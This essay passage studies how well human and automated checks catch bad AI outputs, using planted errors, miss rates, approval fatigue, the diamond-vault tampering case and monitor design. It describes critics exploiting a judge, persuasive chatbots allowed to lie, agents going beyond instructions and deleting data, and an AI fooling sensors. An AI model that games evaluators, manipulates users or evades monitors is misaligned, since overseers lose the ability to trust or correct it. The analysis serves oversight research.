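These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, its objections became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. However, some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

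The judge in this study was an AI, and people may have different weaknesses. But a critic trained on whether people accept its objections has the same incentive as the shop's chatbot. It could also learn to manipulate customers, by raising frightening objections that they can't check.

A helper can also mislead people without any such training. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They were slightly better at noticing when an assessment included something that wasn't in the video than when it left out something that was.

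### What independence would require

A helper is most useful if it catches the outputs that fool the evaluator. Suppose people miss 40 of 100 bad answers, and a critic detects 75 of the 100. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it will detect 30 of the 40 they miss, leaving 10. But it might detect 58 of the 60 that people already catch and only 17 of the 40 they miss, leaving 23. The critic's overall detection rate is the same in both cases, so to find out which is closer to the truth, developers can collect bad answers that people approved and measure how many the critic detects.

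Using several AI helpers may add little, since different models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three AI judges that discussed a debate. When all three were copies of one model, a judge that was right but outvoted switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was wrong but outvoted switched 17.7% of the time. Panels with different models and simulated backgrounds reversed this, to 18.7% and 25.8%, so variety can help.

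The helper also needs its own access to the facts. A critic that reads only the chatbot's description of a television has the same incomplete information as the customer, even if it was trained differently. The shop should give the critic the table of features directly, from a source that the chatbot can't edit.

A critic's reward should depend on whether its objections are correct, not on whether people accept them. CriticGPT's training partly did this, because contractors who had inserted a bug knew about at least one real problem. The shop could reward a critic for objections that the table of features confirms. This is hardest to arrange for questions without such a table, where evaluators also most need help. Kenton and colleagues found that even when the answers were known, a critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

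Finally, at least one helper should play no part in training the system it examines, for the same reason that the shop holds back its panel's verdicts. That helper's weaknesses should also differ from those of any critic used in training.

People don't have to trust a helper as much if it gives them evidence they can check. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of helping people check factual statements that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Only showing search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when that verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made people less accurate than with no help.

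In a later round, when the evaluators had more practice, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than evaluators who had no help.

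## Measuring the human check, and where it gives out

Helping evaluators doesn't always make them more accurate, so any change meant to strengthen a check should be tested by measuring the miss rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the check approves. Calculating the miss rate requires knowing which outputs were bad.

### Planting errors

The most direct method is to plant bad outputs among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers approve. Suppose the shop writes 60 conversations in which a chatbot makes a false claim about a television. The shop mixes them with real conversations, and the panel rejects all 60.

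The panel might still miss such errors occasionally. A panel with miss rate m would catch all 60 with probability (1 − m)^60. That probability is 5% when m is 4.9%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the panel misses fewer than about 5% of errors like these.

| Planted errors | Errors the panel approves | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
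| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit holds only for errors like the planted ones, and a search is more likely to turn up other kinds. Suppose that of every 1,000 bad conversations, 950 contain false claims and 50 leave out a cheaper television that would have suited the customer. If the panel misses 2% of the first group and 80% of the second, it approves 19 conversations with false claims and 40 with omissions, an overall miss rate of about 6%.

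Suppose the developers train the chatbot on the conversations that passed, and its next bad conversations have the same mix as those 59. Most of them are omissions, so the miss rate rises to 55%. After another round, it is 79%. The panel is as good as before, and a new test with planted false claims would give the same reassuring result. Searching more candidates can have a similar effect without any training.

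Testers can narrow this gap by planting real failures, such as conversations that the panel approved before the customer returned the television. They should also avoid errors that are too easy to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowdworkers were paying attention by showing them some answers to the wrong question. The workers rated these lower than the accompanying answer more than 97% of the time. This shows that they were paying attention, but it is only weak evidence that they would notice a wrong date.

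Reviewers should also not know which errors to expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what.

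The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most permission requests with the checker. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and six out of seven testers approved them.

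### Reviewing real outputs again

Planted errors are artificial, so it also helps to have experts review a sample of real outputs without a time limit. The sample has to include outputs the panel approved, because those contain the errors it missed.

Suppose the panel approves 900 of 1,000 conversations. Experts review the 100 rejected ones and agree that 63 were bad. They also review 200 of the approved ones and find that six, or 3%, were bad, which suggests about 27 bad conversations among the 900. The panel therefore missed about 27 of 90 bad conversations, a miss rate of 30%, even though about 97% of the conversations it approved were fine. Because the experts found only six misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%.

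Comparing reviewers with each other is cheaper because it doesn't require anyone to establish the truth. If two reviewers judge the same outputs separately, and neither raises false alarms, the total number of bad outputs is roughly

A × B / C

where A and B are the numbers that each reviewer catches, and C is the number that both catch. The second reviewer caught a share C/A of the first reviewer's finds, and the formula assumes that they caught the same share of everything else.

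Anthropic's test shows how this can go wrong. The checker caught 937 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 143, including 137 that the checker also caught. The formula gives an estimated total of 978, which would mean 35 commands got past both. There were actually 1,053, and 110 got past both. The commands the checker missed were also harder for the testers, who caught only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those the checker caught.

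High agreement between reviewers can mean that they were all right or that the same thing fooled them all, so agreement is more useful as a warning when it is low than as reassurance when it is high. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. The lower score suggests that factual errors were harder to judge.

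Later outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer noticed. Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the agent's actions, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting data from a live database, versus 2.4% of sessions with the automatic checker. These figures aren't miss rates, because flagged sessions aren't typical, the two groups of users may have differed, and a model graded the harm. But they do show that human approval didn't prevent all serious harm.

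### Confident writing

An output's style can affect whether people notice its errors. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

The crowdworkers marked too few answers as factually wrong, and they missed more errors when the answers were assertive. They also reported factual errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found the opposite. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

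Ratings of overall quality correlated with how assertive people found an answer (0.68) and how complex they found its language (0.53). These correlations don't show that style caused the high ratings, because a good answer may simply sound more confident. But a search that optimises such ratings will probably produce more assertive answers whether or not they are better. As preliminary evidence, a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

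Asking reviewers about accuracy separately from overall quality doesn't fully solve the problem. The crowdworkers were also more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it addressed the wrong question, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

These experiments used 2023 models, but the bias was in the readers. The shop could measure this bias in its own panel by writing a hesitant and a confident version of the same false claim about 8K and giving each version to half of the panel. The difference between the two miss rates would show how much the tone matters.

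### Trust without feedback

An assistant can repeatedly mislead people and keep their trust if they never see the correct answers, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Two more of the team's experiments tested students on questions they were unsure about. After four conversations about other questions, the chatbot argued against the student's original answer to a fifth question. The table shows how often students switched to the chatbot's answer.

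| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students saw the correct answers | Students didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Four wrong arguments in a row made no difference when there was no feedback. Even with feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded most students, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance.

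Among students who didn't see the correct answers, those given the always-wrong chatbot reported more errors in a survey afterwards than those given the always-right one. But they had followed its advice just as often, so asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it. Even students who saw the answers couldn't tell whether the chatbot was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

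Trust also started high. In another experiment, AI advisers who disagreed with a participant in their first conversation persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers.

The researchers had told the chatbots to be persuasive and allowed them to lie, so an ordinary assistant might not mislead people as effectively. People also did better when they had some relevant knowledge. Students who received no feedback had their first conversation about a question they felt sure about. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it changed their answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong.

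Planted errors can provide some of the missing feedback. If the shop tells its reviewers after each batch which planted errors they missed, the reviewers have a reason to become more careful. The shop then needs new planted errors for the next test.

### Approval fatigue

Someone supervising an agent may see dozens of permission requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That would be the right response if 97% of requests were safe, so it doesn't prove that users are careless. But in Anthropic's test with planted commands, people blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Many users also avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

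Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had stopped checking its work. Their reasons included time pressure, low stakes and a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided that a task wasn't worth checking, while others realised only later that they had stopped. Another participant pointed out that even in a long exchange, the user may do little more than tell the agent "yes", "no" or to try again. A record of frequent human involvement is therefore weak evidence that anyone was checking.

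One user started checking again after discovering that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment that suggests this caution fades quickly. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes had a hidden defect and sometimes visibly failed its tests. People corrected the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task went well in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

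Asking people for fewer, more substantial decisions may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those users probably rejected a plan because of their preferences, not because they found an error, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

### Work beyond the reviewer's knowledge or time

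Attentive people can also check the wrong things. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, the agent had to calculate what a customer owed. Its code ignored refunds but passed the basic tests that came with the task. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The table shows how far people got with the 71 hidden defects in the experiment.

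| Stage of checking | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the basic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Corrected the defect | 26 |

People corrected two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone made some effort, and the largest share of misses came from not knowing what to test. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a single miss rate for "reviewing code" would mean very little.

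Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners corrected 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This may mean that extra time helps, or just that fixing a defect takes time.

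People's confidence did not indicate whether they had removed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they left it in, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that sends an output to an expert only when the reviewer feels unsure would have missed most of these failures.

Time limits can also make a check unreliable. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, evaluators had three minutes for each answer and approved up to 70% of the wrong ones. An expert with more time could have established the right answers. But if an output is beyond every available expert, nobody can plant a subtle error in similar work or properly review the output afterwards, so the miss rate is probably high and can't be measured.

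### Bad outcomes that look exactly like good ones

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (an AI safety organisation), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case in which even the most careful human check would fail. An AI operates the machinery in a vault to keep thieves away from a diamond. For each of many possible plans, it predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. It then carries out a plan whose predicted video people would approve.

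Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video, which can be identical whether or not the diamond is still there.

A reviewer can't treat two identical videos differently except by chance. If they approve 95% of the safe plans that lead to a particular video, they will also approve 95% of the bad plans that lead to it. Bayes' rule makes the same point:

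odds that the plan is bad after seeing the video = odds beforehand × P(video | bad plan) / P(video | good plan)

If good and bad plans are equally likely to produce the video, the fraction is 1, and watching the video doesn't change the odds that the plan is good. Suppose one in five plans that produce a perfect video is a fake. Any reviewer who approves a plan with a perfect video then has a one-in-five chance of approving a fake, however long they study the video.

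The owner could add more cameras, just as the evaluator of Lang and colleagues' software assistant could ask for a list of its commands. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having, but a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every sensor. They don't want the diamond's safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI can defeat them.

They would prefer to ask the AI. To predict what a tampered camera will show, it must have some internal representation of the tampering. The developers could therefore train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

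- One translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into terms that people understand.
- The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the truth. If the people who provide the training answers make mistakes, training will even favour the second reporter, because that reporter reproduces their mistakes. Planted errors have the same limitation, since whoever plants one has to know it is an error.

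Christiano and colleagues found no training method certain to produce the first reporter. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that such a method exists. For practical use, they suggested training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. That helps if at least one reporter is honest about that plan, but they could all have learned to predict human opinion.

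### When inspection changes what the evaluator wants

The vault's owner at least knows that they want to keep the diamond. The other in-principle limit arises when looking at an option changes the standard people use to judge it.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai notes that machine learning systems tend to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar problems. Even an AI that is trying to do what people want could therefore corrupt their values unintentionally, for example by presenting them with options unlike any they have faced before.

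Suppose a customer wants a television that is easy to use and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot arranges 40 demonstrations, each more beautiful than the last, and by the end the customer cares mainly about the picture. They choose a set with a complicated menu and are delighted with it. The chatbot has said nothing false, the customer has understood everything, and the approval is sincere. But the approval shows only that the television suits what the customer wants now, not that it is easy to use.

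The usual measurements can miss this because it involves no factual error that a tester could plant or an expert could find. Other reviewers who watch the same demonstrations may agree with the customer, and later outcomes look good because the customer stays happy. A record of what the customer wanted beforehand is the only way to detect a change, and it can't show whether the change was for the worse.

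Christiano and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement because it will eventually make the viewer love paperclips. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips and can find nothing wrong with the reasoning that led them there.

As a defence, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the person with versions of themselves who watched other advertisements, where the person had no strong preference beforehand about which to watch. If almost all of the other versions think the paperclip plan is a bad idea, the conclusion probably depends on something the person wouldn't have endorsed. Nobody has to understand how the manipulation works. But the AI would have to predict reliably what each version would have thought, and they don't know whether that is possible.

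They also propose keeping the person who evaluates a possible future separate from the people who live in it. An AI then gains nothing by making those people easy to please. The shop could similarly ask people who haven't seen the demonstrations to judge the purchase against the customer's original request. These judges would notice the complicated menu but might also reject a choice the customer had good reasons to make.

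### Asking less of the check

One response to these limits is to restrict what the evaluator sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach for the automatic checker, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action.

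In Anthropic's tests, showing the checker the hidden material made it less accurate. Hiding the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

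People could review work in the same way, judging the chatbot's recommendation against the table of features without reading its sales pitch. This protects them from confident writing and some attempts to change what they want. But it also hides good arguments, and it doesn't help against a faked video, since the video is the evidence.

Requiring reversible steps reduces the harm from missed errors. Claude Code can edit files in a project without asking the checker, because users can review the changes and restore earlier versions. The checker pays particular attention to actions that would destroy data or send it elsewhere. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of bad actions, and users later discover 90% of the missed ones in time to undo them. Only 2% of bad actions then do lasting harm, compared with 20% if nobody could undo them.

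That tenfold improvement depends on somebody noticing the problem. Someone who doesn't know their diamond is fake has no reason to undo anything, and neither does a person who has come to love paperclips. Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. Deleting a leaked password from a website doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

The remaining option is to refuse anything that people can't check. For the vault, that means rejecting plans that nobody can follow, however good the video looks. If one in five such plans is a fake, approving them makes sense only if losing the diamond is less than four times as bad as protecting it is good. In practice, the owner wouldn't know the proportion of fakes, and a larger search could raise it.

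Christiano and colleagues accept that avoiding incomprehensible plans would remove the risk, but they worry that such plans may work so well that somebody will use them even if more careful people refuse. The shop has an easier choice. It can forbid the chatbot to recommend a television to a customer who insists on 8K unless the table lists the television's resolution. If 30% of the televisions with no listed resolution do have 8K, some customers will miss one that would have suited them.
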